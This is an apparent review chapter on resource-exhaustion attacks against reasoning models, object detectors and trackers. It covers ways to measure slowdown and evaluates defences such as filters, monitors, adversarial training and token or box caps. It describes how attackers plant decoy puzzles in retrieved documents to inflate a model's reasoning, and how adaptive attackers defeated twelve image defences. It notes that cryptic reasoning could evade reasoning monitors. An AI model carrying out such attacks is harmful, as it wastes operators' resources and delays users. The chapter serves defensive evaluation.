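The paper's most striking number, 286.7, is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt, so it doesn't compare an attacked request with an ordinary one. AIME problems score 97 on this measure without any attack. The measure also gives shorter prompts higher scores. The version that scored 286.7 produced 17,096 tokens on average, while a version that produced 18,759 scored only 103.7 because its prompts were three times as long. The measure is still useful for judging whether a limit on prompt length would help.

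Every slowdown factor should be reported with the absolute increase in latency. In a test of DeepSloth, the attack on early-exit networks, a small device answered easy images itself and sent the rest to the cloud. Gu and colleagues report that the attack raised average latency from 0.5 milliseconds on one set of images, and from 7.4 on the other, to about 11 on both. The slowdown factors were about 22 and 1.5.

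A slowdown factor also depends on the test setting. When Kumar and colleagues retested ReasoningBomb on o1 with factual questions that the model also had to answer, reasoning rose only from 920 to 1,100 tokens. The original result came from puzzles sent on their own, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Attacks that run to the limit

Some attacks keep a model generating until it reaches the operator's maximum length, so the slowdown factor depends mostly on that limit. If a normal response has 200 tokens, the same attack gives a factor of about 10 with a limit of 2,048 tokens and about 164 with a limit of 32,768.

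Default output limits can be far higher than a typical translation needs. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens.

When output length barely varies between repeated runs, the attack may have reached the model's output limit. When one version of ReasoningBomb pushed Nemotron 3 close to its limit, output length varied by about 1 per cent between runs, compared with 14 per cent across all ten models. Liu and colleagues explain that length has little room to vary so close to the limit.

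An evaluator can check whether the output token limit determined the measured slowdown by logging why each response ended and repeating part of the test with twice the limit. If the token count also doubles, the original slowdown factor reflected the limit. It would then be more useful to report the share of requests that reach the limit and the resources each of them uses.

The survey of language-model threats by Zhang and colleagues makes a related distinction between overthinking, where the model writes too much but stays on the task and stops normally, and unbounded drift, where it falls into loops or otherwise fails to end normally. A slowdown factor can describe an overthinking attack, but drift tends to run until something outside the model stops it, so its factor depends on that outside limit.

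### Tokens, seconds, joules and dollars

| Measure | What it is good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Work (tokens, candidate boxes) | Comparing tests on different hardware | Waiting, data movement and the different cost of each unit |
| Elapsed time | Deadlines and users' experience | Whether the cause was the input, the hardware or other traffic |
| Energy | Batteries and electricity use | Delay, and often the difference between an estimate and a measurement |
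| Money | Bills and budgets | Harm to users who wait, and costs under a flat fee |

Gu and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure of work alongside any elapsed time. The two can differ greatly. Groundswell, for example, increased the number of candidate boxes by a far larger factor than the detection time.

Even a token count is ambiguous unless it specifies which tokens it includes. In the ReasoningBomb tests, responses to an older attack called AutoDoS averaged 11,585 tokens but only 1,187 reasoning tokens. The response count is almost as high as for competition maths, but the reasoning count alone would make the attack look harmless. Logging input, reasoning and visible output tokens separately avoids this problem.

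Prices can also change how models compare. Under the attack by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5 used about 1.7 times as many tokens as o3-mini. At the prices they give, $10 per million tokens for GPT-5 and $4.40 for o3-mini, each attacked request cost nearly four times as much with GPT-5.

Energy figures for specialised chips are often estimates. In the attack on networks that communicate in pulses, researchers multiplied the number of operations by a fixed energy per operation, which left out the chip's constant power use. Energy still needs an absolute figure, because a small percentage rise in operations can add more energy than a larger one. A single pattern added to every input raised operations by only 9 per cent on one data set, the smallest rise among the three data sets, but it added the most energy there, an estimated 808 microjoules per input. At one input a second, that is about 7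 watt-hours a year.

### Counting the wrong boxes

A measure of work has to count whatever makes the stage slow. For non-maximum suppression (NMS), that is the number of candidate boxes that enter it, but the EVADE study by Monteuuis and colleagues counted the boxes that leave it. They had good reason to prefer counts to times, since counts don't change with the hardware.

In the tested software, non-maximum suppression (NMS) finishes its comparisons before a final step cuts the list of remaining candidates to a maximum length, 300 by default. If 20,000 candidates enter, NMS has up to 200 million pairs to compare. Lowering the maximum from 300 to 10 limits the reported count to 10 but removes none of that work.

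In the study, a maximum of 10 reduced the number of boxes left by the four attacks from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. Gu and colleagues point out that this can't show that NMS ran faster. The number of boxes leaving NMS is the right count for the tracker, which has to process them.

### Results that vary by chance

A reasoning model's responses to the same question can vary widely in length. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times. For the model MiniMax-M2 on SimpleBench, responses averaged 11,256 tokens, and the longest of the three runs exceeded the shortest by about 17,500 tokens on average. With only one run per question, a large part of an apparent slowdown could be random variation.

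The measured slowdown also varies with the choice of questions. Kumar and colleagues report that o1 averaged 570 reasoning tokens on ordinary FreshQA questions in one experiment and 920 in another. For the same number of tokens under attack, the slowdown factor would be 1.6 times as high with the 570-token baseline as with the 920-token one.

How the evaluator averages also matters. Suppose an attack raises one question from 100 tokens to 1,000 and another from 1,000 to 2,000. Total use rises 2.7-fold, but the average of the two factors, 10 and 2, is 6. The total is the right figure for a bill. For the typical effect on a question, logarithms work better because they treat a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite, which stops a few huge ratios from dominating. The calculation has three steps:

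1. Run each question *i* several times with and without the attack, and average the logarithms of the token counts in each condition.
2. Subtract the clean average from the attacked one to get a log ratio, *dᵢ*.
3. Average *dᵢ* over the *n* questions and convert back: the factor is exp(*d̄*), where *d̄* is that average.

In the example, this gives about 4.5. A 95 per cent confidence interval is exp(*d̄* ± *t* · *s*/√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the log ratios and *t* is close to 2 for large samples. With 50 questions, a factor of 8 and *s* = 0.8, the interval runs from 6.4 to 10.

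The sample size in this formula is the number of questions, not the number of runs. If the evaluator ran each question 20 times and treated the 1,000 results as independent, the interval would shrink to about 7.6 to 8.4. That interval would be too narrow, because repeated runs reduce the noise for each question but provide no information about other questions. Gu and colleagues make the same point about timing one image repeatedly. For a shared server, they treat each full run of the workload as one observation, since the requests in it affect one another.

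Success rates can also hide chance variation. In the BadThink experiments, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the reasoning was more than twice as long as the clean median. This threshold counts a 2.1-fold increase the same as a 40-fold one. Some clean runs would also exceed it. If the natural logarithms of clean lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, about one in six clean runs is more than twice as long as the median. An evaluator who uses such a threshold should report how often clean runs cross it.

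Small effects are the hardest to confirm. Gu and colleagues report that a later study, which introduced the SkipSponge attack, could not reproduce the 2020 sponge results on image classifiers and found an energy increase of at most about 3 per cent. But the 2020 study, by Shumailov and colleagues, had reported only 1 to 3 per cent for standard classifiers, so the two studies may disagree less than the failed reproduction suggests. Neither supports a claim that sponge images greatly slow standard classifiers.

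### The slowest requests and the missed deadlines

An average can hide a severe delay for a few users. Suppose 1,000 requests normally take 2 seconds each, and an attack makes 20 of them take 60 seconds. The mean rises to about 3.2 seconds. The median and the 95th percentile stay at 2 seconds, while the 99th percentile rises to 60 seconds. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting all three percentiles and measuring ordinary users' requests separately from the attacker's. The 99th percentile needs a large sample, since even with 1,000 requests, only ten fall above it.

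A server that replies quickly may still be rejecting half the requests it receives. Goodput, the number of useful requests completed per second, accounts for those rejections. Blank or truncated responses should not count towards it.

For a vehicle, the main measure is the share of frames that miss the deadline. Gu and colleagues prefer the absolute rise in this share to the ratio, because a well-designed system normally misses almost no deadlines and the ratio would therefore be enormous or undefined. For example, a rise from 0 to 62 per cent counts as 62 percentage points.

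Tardiness measures how late a result is, which the miss rate doesn't show. If a result is due at time *d* and arrives at time *f*, its tardiness is *f* − *d* when it is late and zero otherwise. A system that misses one deadline in ten by a millisecond has the same miss rate as one that misses one in ten by half a second. It also matters whether the misses are consecutive. Thirty misses scattered over a minute may be tolerable, but thirty in a row leave a 30-frame-a-second camera system without a timely result for a second.

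Recovery time is how long a system takes to return to its normal speed after the attack ends. It matters for trackers, which keep false tracks for a while, and for servers with a queue to clear.

### What the attack costs the attacker

A large slowdown is less worrying if the attack costs more than the damage it causes. Gu and colleagues separate the cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and count failed attempts. If moderators remove nine of every ten altered web pages, the attacker has to alter ten pages for each one that survives. The damage should include only the costs that the attack adds for the victim.

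Some published ratios mix these quantities. DeepSloth's headline factor of 1.5 to 5 is the added delay divided by the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends altering each image, not the factor by which the network slowed. The attacker's effort matters less in attacks on vehicles, since someone who wants to cause a crash may be willing to put in a lot of it.

### Is there a standard?

Gu and colleagues say the field has no agreed measure of success and no standard description of the attacker. They propose that every evaluation report the attacker's access and budget, a work measure, the baseline, the effect on the whole system, and any active limits or monitors. For a pipeline, they also ask for the figures needed to tell whether a slower stage causes a miss, such as that stage's normal share of the total time.

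Other proposals cover less. ReasoningBomb's criteria for a practical attack, such as a short prompt and natural-looking text, help compare attackers' methods, but they don't require an ordinary baseline or a measurement of harm to other users. The categories used by Zhang and colleagues describe how the output grows, but not how much extra time or computation that growth requires. Gu and colleagues' list is the most useful starting point among these proposals, though it comes from a survey and sets no pass mark.

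### A test plan for an assistant and a camera

The following plan applies these measures to a customer-support assistant that reads company documents and to a vehicle camera pipeline with a 33-millisecond deadline. The sample sizes and limits are examples, and operators should set their own before testing.

| | Support assistant | Vehicle camera |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 200 real questions with known answers and their usual documents | 40 driving clips of 20 seconds, ten of them crowded |
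| Attack | A decoy problem in one document | Altered pixels from second 5 to second 15, prepared on other clips |
| Controls | The clean document; the document with ordinary text as long as the decoy; 50 naturally hard questions | The clean clip; the clip with random noise of the same strength |
| Repeats | Five runs of each version, in random order | Three runs of each version, in random order |
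| Work logged | Input, reasoning and output tokens; tool calls; reason for stopping | Boxes entering and leaving NMS; active tracks |
| Time logged | Time to first token; total time | Time in each stage; time from image capture to final output |
| Outcome logged | Correctness of each answer; price | Tracking accuracy; misses, tardiness and recovery; use of the fallback |
| Pass criterion | Upper end of the interval for the token factor below 3; under 1 per cent of responses cut off; accuracy within 2 points of clean | Misses rise by at most 0.1 percentage points; never more than two in a row; recovery within a second; accuracy within 2 points of clean |

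For the assistant, the main comparison is between the decoy puzzle and ordinary text of the same length, which separates the puzzle's effect from the effect of a longer document. The hard questions show what the service already has to handle. With 200 questions and the same spread as in the earlier example, the estimated factor would be accurate to within about 12 per cent. In the FreshQA test by Kumar and colleagues, o1 had a factor of about 13, so it would have failed.

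The assistant also needs a load test, because testing one request at a time doesn't show how an attack delays other users. The operator replays an ordinary hour of traffic at normal and peak load, with 0, 1 and 10 per cent of requests attacked, and repeats each combination ten times. The assistant passes if, with 1 per cent of requests attacked at peak load, ordinary users' 99th-percentile latency rises by less than 10 per cent and goodput falls by less than 2 per cent.

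The camera procedure is adapted from *TrackFlood*, which timed clean and attacked versions of the same frames on the target computer, after a warm-up and with clock speeds fixed. Its total excluded image preparation and decoding the detector's output, so this plan times the whole path from capture to output. *TrackFlood* also tested random noise, which left the number of detections almost unchanged at 7.3 and 7.7 per frame, compared with 7.5 on clean images and 10.5 under attack. That test used only six frames and did not measure time on the vehicle computer, so this plan runs the noise control on every clip.

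Each clip counts as one observation in the camera test, because tracks carry over from frame to frame. If all 40 clips pass, up to about 7 per cent of similar clips could still fail under the same attack, at 95 per cent confidence.

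## Can the attacks be detected, filtered or trained away?

Several defences stop particular published attacks, but most reduce accuracy or need extra computation, and researchers have tested few of them against an attacker who knows about the defence. Detection is difficult because harmless inputs can also need a lot of computation. A competition maths problem takes a lot of reasoning, and an image of a crowded street makes an object detector produce many candidate boxes.

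A monitor that raised an alarm at 10,000 tokens would flag many competition problems, which averaged nearly 12,000 tokens in the ReasoningBomb tests. It could also miss OverThink's planted puzzle, which raised o1's average on factual questions to only about 7,000 tokens.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90 per cent of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million requests:

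- 1,000 are hostile, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are ordinary, and the detector flags 9,990 of them.

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8 per cent, are correct. In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are hostile, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

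A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. In that case, the two would both flag the same 810 hostile requests and about 100 ordinary ones, so 89 per cent of the requests flagged by both would be hostile. But a hard but ordinary question is likely to set off any detector that responds to heavy computation, so the two would often make the same mistakes.

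The harm from false alarms depends on how the operator responds. Blocking every flagged request would turn away 11 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Rerunning a flagged request without the suspicious document would do much less harm.

At 30 frames a second, a camera system with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour. Many would probably come from busy scenes, where the vehicle most needs its detections. TrackShield, a defence for trackers, includes a monitor that checks for unusual numbers of tracks and can delete tracks that look false. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that, when there was no attack, a cautious alarm threshold lowered tracking accuracy (MOTA) by about 1 point, while the most sensitive threshold lowered it from 57.19 to 14.70.

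Liu and colleagues found that the detectors they tested on ReasoningBomb, which uses crafted prompts, missed at least 98 per cent of attacks, whether they screened prompts, outputs or both. According to the survey, this is a reason to doubt those detectors, but it doesn't prove that detection can't work.

### Filtering and rewriting retrieved text

The guardrail products that failed to flag OverThink's planted text look for signs such as arbitrary strings or forbidden content, and a maths puzzle has neither. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested two ways of cleaning retrieved text before the reasoning model reads it. In the first, GPT-4o keeps only the text relevant to the user's question. In the second, a language model paraphrases the text, which may break the puzzle while preserving most of the facts.

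The tests used MuSR's invented stories and a planted Markov decision process. Contextual correctness measures how far the answer sticks to the user's question.

| Defence | Planted text | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy (%) | Contextual correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,174 | 544 | 60 | 100 |
| None | General | 1,520 | 3,710 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter | General | 378 | 3,034 | 0 | 0 |
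| Filter | Page-specific | 418 | 454 | 30 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | General | 348 | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | Page-specific | 668 | 820 | 40 | 100 |

(The paper's text gives 40 per cent accuracy for the filter with page-specific insertions, but it also says that accuracy fell by about half, which fits the 30 in its table.)

With the general insertion, the filter seems to have kept the puzzle and removed the story. The planted text was about 346 tokens long, and only 378 tokens of input remained after filtering. The model still used 3,034 reasoning tokens, and its answers were entirely about the puzzle. A user would notice this, so the attack would no longer be hidden. These results contradict the paper's statement that the filter effectively removes planted puzzles.

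With the page-specific insertion, the filter brought reasoning back to its normal length but halved accuracy, probably because it removed facts tied to the puzzle.

Paraphrasing worked better against the general insertion. Reasoning fell to less than half its normal length, and accuracy was 50 per cent. With the page-specific insertion, reasoning was still about 1.5 times its normal length. The comparison didn't include an undefended run with that insertion, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown paraphrasing removed.

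Both defences also shortened the stories a great deal. MuSR questions depend on clues scattered through a story, so a shorter version may lose some of them even without an attack. The comparison doesn't include a run of the defences on clean stories, which would have measured this loss. The accuracy figures are also very noisy. Without any defence, accuracy was 60 per cent on clean stories and 100 per cent under attack, which is hard to explain except by chance. The paper says it used five questions for its smaller experiments, but accuracies of 30 and 50 per cent can't come from five questions answered once each.

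The reasoning counts don't include the tokens the filter itself uses. For every question, hostile or not, the filter reads about 1,500 tokens and writes up to about 400. Without a defence, the general insertion added about 3,200 reasoning tokens to each attacked request. If one request in 1,000 were hostile, the attack would add an average of about 3 tokens per request, and the filter could write over 100 times as many. Ignoring the tokens read and assuming equal prices for generated tokens, a filter that removed every puzzle would save money only if more than about one request in eight were hostile. A cheaper filtering model would lower that threshold, and an operator could reduce the cost further by filtering only documents from untrusted sources.

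### Monitoring the reasoning

Kumar and colleagues also propose using a small model or a set of simple rules to monitor the reasoning for signs of a planted task. They did not test this, but their examples suggest that such signs can appear. In one, the model described the puzzle as a possible attempt to manipulate it and answered from the story alone. In another, it called the prompt strange but solved the puzzle anyway. A monitor that compared the reasoning with the user's question might have stopped the second run early.

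When API customers cannot see the reasoning, the provider would have to run the monitor. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that pressure in a prompt can make a model's reasoning more cryptic, which could make monitoring less reliable.

Kumar and colleagues also propose choosing the amount of reasoning from the user's question before the model reads any retrieved text, so that a planted page can't influence the choice. This would not help when the attacker writes the question, and it could allow too little reasoning for some honest questions that look simple until the model reads the documents. They did not test this proposal either.

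Monitors that look for repetition may miss a planted puzzle, because a model solving one may do new work at every step. They are built to catch loops. RecurrentDetector, for example, looks for repeating patterns in a model's internal activity and stops the model if it has entered a loop.

### Training models to reason less

Researchers have developed many ways to shorten reasoning, mostly to save money on ordinary questions. In their March 2026 survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues write that most methods against overthinking are meant to improve efficiency, and only a few to defend against attacks. They found few defences designed for reasoning that never ends, and little work on protecting agents. The table shows examples from the survey by Gu and colleagues.

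| Method | How it works | Reported result | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise CoT | The prompt asks for brief reasoning | Responses about 48% shorter | None reported |
| TALE | The prompt includes a token budget based on estimated difficulty | Reasoning length adjusts to the question | None reported |
| CoT-Valve | Training adds a control for reasoning length | 741 → 225 tokens on school maths, with under 0.2% accuracy loss | None reported |
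| Conformal Thinking | A statistical rule stops reasoning when the model is confident or unlikely to improve | Controlled risk of stopping too early | No adaptive attack |
| PD3F | The server schedules costly requests and ends excessive output early | Up to 500% more capacity under hostile load | Yes, but no adaptive attack |

An instruction to be brief is the weakest of these controls, because the model may not follow it and an attacker who writes the prompt can remove it. Training changes the model, so an attacker can't delete it from the prompt, but it still doesn't guarantee a maximum length.

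Shorter reasoning can reduce the number of tokens an attack adds without reducing its amplification factor. Suppose training cut all reasoning by 70 per cent, roughly CoT-Valve's result on school maths. A planted puzzle that had raised reasoning from 750 tokens to 13,500 would now raise it from 225 to 4,050, which is still a factor of 18. o1 behaved much like this when Kumar and colleagues lowered its effort setting. Training could help less in practice, because a method that removes needless checking from easy questions may save little on a puzzle that takes many steps to solve.

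Training can work well when it includes examples that resemble the attack. Gu and colleagues describe a defence for a version of the language model BERT with early exits. The SlowBERT attack made inputs pass through 11.49 layers on average before exiting. After further training on sentences with swapped or replaced words, attacked inputs exited after 6.1 to 6.4 layers, no later than ordinary inputs had before the training. But the training also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the data set.

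### Training a detector for the device it runs on

*Can't Slow me Down* adapts adversarial training to defend object detectors against latency attacks. In adversarial training, a program alters the training images to make the model fail, and the model learns to give the right output anyway.

The alterations were chosen to increase the objectness loss, which measures the detector's errors in judging whether a box contains an object. They affected the detector's output in nearly the same way as the Overload attack. The program mostly alters the background, where phantoms appear most easily, and leaves a rectangle around each real object unaltered. Larger rectangles preserve more accuracy on clean images but allow more phantoms under attack.

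Second, the training takes account of the device's speed. Let *R* be the time left for non-maximum suppression after the network has run. Using the researchers' model of NMS time, *αn*²/*S* + *βn*/*B*, the largest number of candidate boxes that the device can process in time is

*n*ₘₐₓ = (*S*/2*α*) × (√(*β*²/*B*² + 4*αR*/*S*) − *β*/*B*).

(The paper prints the formula with a minus sign inside the root and without the final term, but that version doesn't follow from its own model.) Training adjusts the rectangles until the average number of boxes under attack is below this limit. When comparisons take nearly all the time, as on small boards, the limit is close to √(*SR*/*α*). A processor that compares boxes twice as fast can then handle only about 41 per cent more of them.

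On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, or about 23 milliseconds per image, which meets a 33-millisecond deadline. The table shows the defence's effect on the small YOLOv5's average precision. VOC, like COCO, is a collection of everyday photographs, and BDD contains driving scenes.

| Images | Clean, before → after training | Under Overload, before → after training |
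|---|---|---|
| VOC | 73.3 → 68.9 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 → 43.6 | 7.9 → 36.7 |
| BDD | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise their method's smallest accuracy loss, 4.4 points on clean VOC images, which are everyday photographs. On driving scenes the loss was 16.1 points, nearly a third of the original score. The speed measurements also come from VOC. On clean driving scenes, the new method did little better than two earlier kinds of adversarial training, which scored 34.0 and 33.8.

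How much the defence helps also depends on the detector. In a test with NVIDIA's TensorRT software on the same board, Overload slowed YOLOv5 from 19.2 milliseconds to 87.7, and training brought this back to 19.9. The same attack slowed YOLOv8 only from 18.2 milliseconds to 21.7, which meets the deadline even without the defence. Training lowered YOLOv8's score on clean driving scenes by 14.1 points but raised its score under attack from 5.7 to 36.0, so for this detector it is mainly a defence against wrong detections.

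### Purifying and compressing images

A purifier is meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before the detector processes it. The EVADE study, *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested one called PDM-Pure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It also tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and can destroy a delicate pixel pattern.

According to Gu and colleagues, the four attacks made the smallest YOLOv8 output between 152 and 300 boxes. With PDM-Pure, it output 5 boxes under every attack, the same as for clean images. Results on two other detectors were similar. JPEG compression worked nearly as well on the smallest YOLOv8, except that 55 boxes remained under Overload. It was less reliable on a small YOLOv12, where 64 boxes remained under the Daedalus attack.

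The study counted the boxes left after NMS and did not measure the time saved. Purification happens before detection, so fewer boxes probably entered NMS too, but the test doesn't confirm this. An operator would also have to count the purifier's running time, because a purifier that took 50 milliseconds would miss a 33-millisecond deadline even without an attack.

Another defence resizes images before detection. Gu and colleagues report that it cut NMS time by 90.18 per cent on a large YOLOv5 model under attack.

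DefQ protects early-exit networks with a modified form of JPEG compression that removes the image frequencies the DeepSloth attack typically changes. It restored the early-exit rate to at least 85 per cent on three networks. Its designers suggested that defences of this kind would also withstand attackers who adapted to them.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

An adaptive attacker takes the defence into account when preparing the input. In the GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues tested such an attacker on the system that sends an image to a cloud model when a small local model is unsure. They placed twelve image-processing defences that required no retraining in front of the small model. These included JPEG compression, added noise, blurring filters, random resizing and reducing the number of colours.

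Attackers usually find harmful pixel changes by calculating how each pixel affects the model's output. Compression can block that calculation, and random resizing makes its result unreliable. The adaptive attackers used a smooth approximation of any step that blocked the calculation, and averaged the calculation over many runs of any random step. With these standard methods, they defeated all twelve defences. At least 99.8 per cent of attacked images went to the cloud, compared with about 46 per cent of ordinary images.

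This result counts against the prediction by DefQ's designers, but it is not a test of DefQ, which protects a different kind of network. It also does not prove that an adaptive attacker would defeat PDM-Pure on an object detector. The attackers in this test could alter digital images directly, which gave them more control than an attacker with a projector or a sticker would have. Still, JPEG compression, a defence in both studies, looked strong in EVADE, where the attackers did not account for it, but failed in GateDrain, where they did.

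Gu and colleagues write in their survey's summary that none of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an adaptive latency attacker, but the survey's entry on GateDrain describes such a test. The survey and the GateDrain study share an author, so a replication by another group would strengthen the result.

A non-adaptive test can rule out a defence, because a defence that fails against an attacker who ignores it will also fail against one who studies it. This rules out the guardrail products that let OverThink's text through, for example. A defence that does well in such a test protects against people who reuse a published attack unchanged. That is useful, since many attackers may lack the skill or access to do more. But results such as 43 frames a second or 5 boxes per image describe the defence's performance against those particular attacks and may be close to its best case.

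For text, OverThink's page-specific insertion is close to an adaptive attack, because Kumar and colleagues designed it with filters in mind. The filter stopped the slowdown but lost half the correct answers. The defence would have looked successful if only reasoning tokens had been measured.

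## Can hard limits on computation stop them?

A hard limit stops an attack from using more than a set amount of computation. The attacker can still use everything up to that limit, which also cuts off legitimate requests that need more. Unlike a detector or a filter, a hard limit doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so an attacker can't get past it by looking harmless.

### Which controls guarantee a maximum

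A limit on computation is hard only if software outside the model counts the work and stops it at the limit. Instructions to be brief and training for shorter reasoning are therefore not hard limits.

Statistical stopping rules such as Conformal Thinking use software to stop the reasoning, as a hard limit does, but rely on an estimate to decide when. Developers set the rule using sample questions, and an attacker can choose inputs unlike them. Gu and colleagues write in their survey that these rules control the expected amount of computation but don't guarantee a maximum.

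| Control | What happens at the limit | Guaranteed maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| Output-token limit | The server stops the response | Yes, for each response |
| Reasoning budget that the server enforces | The server ends the reasoning | Yes, for the reasoning |
| Reasoning budget written in the prompt | The model may go over it | No |
| Effort setting | The model aims for shorter or longer reasoning | None shown: o1's average rose 14-fold under attack at low effort |
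| Statistical stopping rule | Software stops the reasoning when the estimate says so | No |
| Training for brevity | Nothing | No |
| Enforced spending limit | The provider stops serving the account | Yes, for the bill |

A setting's name doesn't show whether it is enforced. A "thinking budget" may be a hard limit at which the server ends the reasoning, or only a target for the model. An operator can check by setting a low budget, sending laborious puzzles and looking for responses that exceed it. One overrun proves that the budget isn't a hard limit, but a test without any is inconclusive.

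### A token limit worked through

Suppose an assistant normally uses 750 tokens per response and the operator sets a limit of 8,000. A planted puzzle that would have multiplied token use by 18 can still multiply it by about 10.7 (8,000/750). The limit might have had little effect on OverThink's nine-model test, where o1's average under attack stayed below 8,000 tokens, but it would cut off the answers to many competition maths problems.

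A lower limit reduces the computation an attacker can waste but cuts off more responses to legitimate requests. The table assumes that these legitimate responses average 750 tokens and that the logarithms of their lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Limit (tokens) | Highest possible factor | Honest answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 10.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 1 in 100 |
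| 1,500 | 2 | 9 in 100 |

A service with a wider mix of questions would cut off more answers at the higher limits.

Even a generous limit caps the extra computation an attack can cause. If the limit is 8,000 tokens and 1 per cent of requests are hostile, the average can't exceed 0.99 × 750 + 0.01 × 8,000, or about 823 tokens, which is 10 per cent above the normal 750. An operator can buy enough capacity for that increase, but can't plan for an attack with no maximum.

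### Limits before and after an expensive stage

An admission cap limits how many items enter an expensive stage, and an emission cap limits how many results leave it. The detection limit in the EVADE study, *Latency NMS Attacks*, is an emission cap. It shortens the final list only after non-maximum suppression (NMS) has compared all the candidate boxes, which for 20,000 boxes can mean 200 million pairs. An admission cap of 1,000 takes effect earlier:

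1. The software sorts the 20,000 boxes by confidence and keeps the top 1,000.
2. NMS compares those, which means at most 499,500 pairs.
3. It deletes the duplicates and passes on the survivors.

The admission cap reduces the possible comparisons 400-fold. The software still has to sort all 20,000 boxes, but sorting time grows only slightly faster than the number of boxes.

EVADE's emission cap helps the tracker by sending it fewer boxes per frame. It also worked against four differently designed attacks without distinguishing between them. But Gu and colleagues point out that the researchers set the cap at 10 to match the largest number of objects in any of their test images, and that the same cap would discard real objects in dense traffic.

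When Chen and colleagues presented the Overload attack in 2023, they had already suggested capping the number of boxes admitted to NMS, but warned that a strict cap could make the detector ignore some objects. They also suggested a limit on running time, which operators would have to reset for each type of hardware. According to the survey, no one has yet published measurements of how NMS time under attack changes with the number of boxes admitted.

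In text generation, a limit on output also limits the computation needed to produce it, because the model runs one generation step for each output token.

### A limit inside the tracker

Gu and colleagues designed TrackShield against SlowTrack, the attack that fills a tracker with false tracks. The defence combines a hard limit with two responses to unusual activity:

- A guard, which is always on, limits how many tracks and detections enter each of the tracker's three matching stages.
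- When the workload looks abnormal, a cap allows at most 15 new tracks per frame.
- If the workload looks abnormal in at least three of the last five frames, the defence also deletes suspicious tracks. These are tracks that meet two of three conditions: they are less than three frames old, they have matched fewer than two further detections, or the detector's confidence in them is low.

The researchers set the guard's limits slightly above the 99th percentile of normal use. For the main test video, the guard admitted at most 24 tracks and 20 detections to the first stage, 4 and 19 to the second, and 2 and 4 to the third. These limits allow at most 564 comparisons per frame, while the attack could cause more than 800,000 without the guard.

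The table shows results on a Jetson AGX Orin with a 50-millisecond deadline.

| Condition | Mean tracks | Tracking time (ms) | 99th-percentile total time (ms) | Missed deadlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 | 41.4 | 0 |
| No attack, full defence | 20.5 | 4.35 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 190.9 | 100 |
| Attack, new-track cap and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.18 | 94.6 | 100 |
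| Attack, guard only | 489.7 | 12.62 | 58.4 | 79.6 |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 | 48.8 | 0.7 |

The guard alone removed 93 per cent of the tracking time that the attack had added, but four in five frames still missed the 50-millisecond deadline. The pipeline normally takes about 40 milliseconds, and the remaining delay pushed the average frame just past the deadline.

Much of that delay probably came from tracks that the guard had excluded from matching. This version of the tracker keeps many of them indefinitely, so it still has to predict their positions and rank them in every frame. The guard therefore guarantees a limit on the number of comparisons but not on the total time.

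Deleting tracks solved the timing problem but also removed real objects. A track in its first frame always meets the conditions on age and matches, so during a sustained alarm the defence deletes every new track. In a separate accuracy test under attack, the defence left only 36 false boxes, but the tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real ones, compared with 8,263 without the defence.

The researchers also tried a less strict rule that exempted tracks in their first frame. It let through 6,021 false boxes, and the tracker still missed more than 95 per cent of the real ones.

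The gentler rule prevented the collapse in accuracy that a very sensitive alarm causes on ordinary video. But the defence can do more damage than a weak attack. On the one video where SlowTrack had little effect, TrackShield cut the average number of tracks to 4, about a tenth of normal.

Some trackers also compare objects' appearance, using a network that processes every detection before matching begins. When the researchers added their caps and track deletion to one such tracker, the average number of tracks under attack fell from 3,975 to fewer than 2. Tracking time per frame fell only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds, compared with 0.11 seconds without an attack. The appearance network, which ran before these defenses could remove anything, took about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds. Each condition was timed only once, but the gap is too large for ordinary timing variation to explain.

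### A limit in front of the tracker

*TrackFlood* tests a simpler cap on how many detections pass from the detector to the tracker. A cap at this point would also limit the work of an appearance network. One version passes on only the most confident detections in the whole image. Another divides the image into regions and passes on at most three detections from each, so that an attacker can't fill the tracker with phantoms scattered across the image.

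For each cap, the table shows the share of detections from clean images that it let through, and how many times longer the pipeline took under attack than normal.

| Detector | Cap | Clean detections admitted (%) | End-to-end factor under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100 | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 40 per image | 97 | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR | 20 per image | 70 | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 per image | 42 | 1.01 |
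| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33 | 1.04 |
| YOLO26 | None | 100 | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 15 per image | 100 | 1.16 |
| YOLO26 | 10 per image | 95 | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 per image | 67 | 1.03 |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88 | 1.09 |

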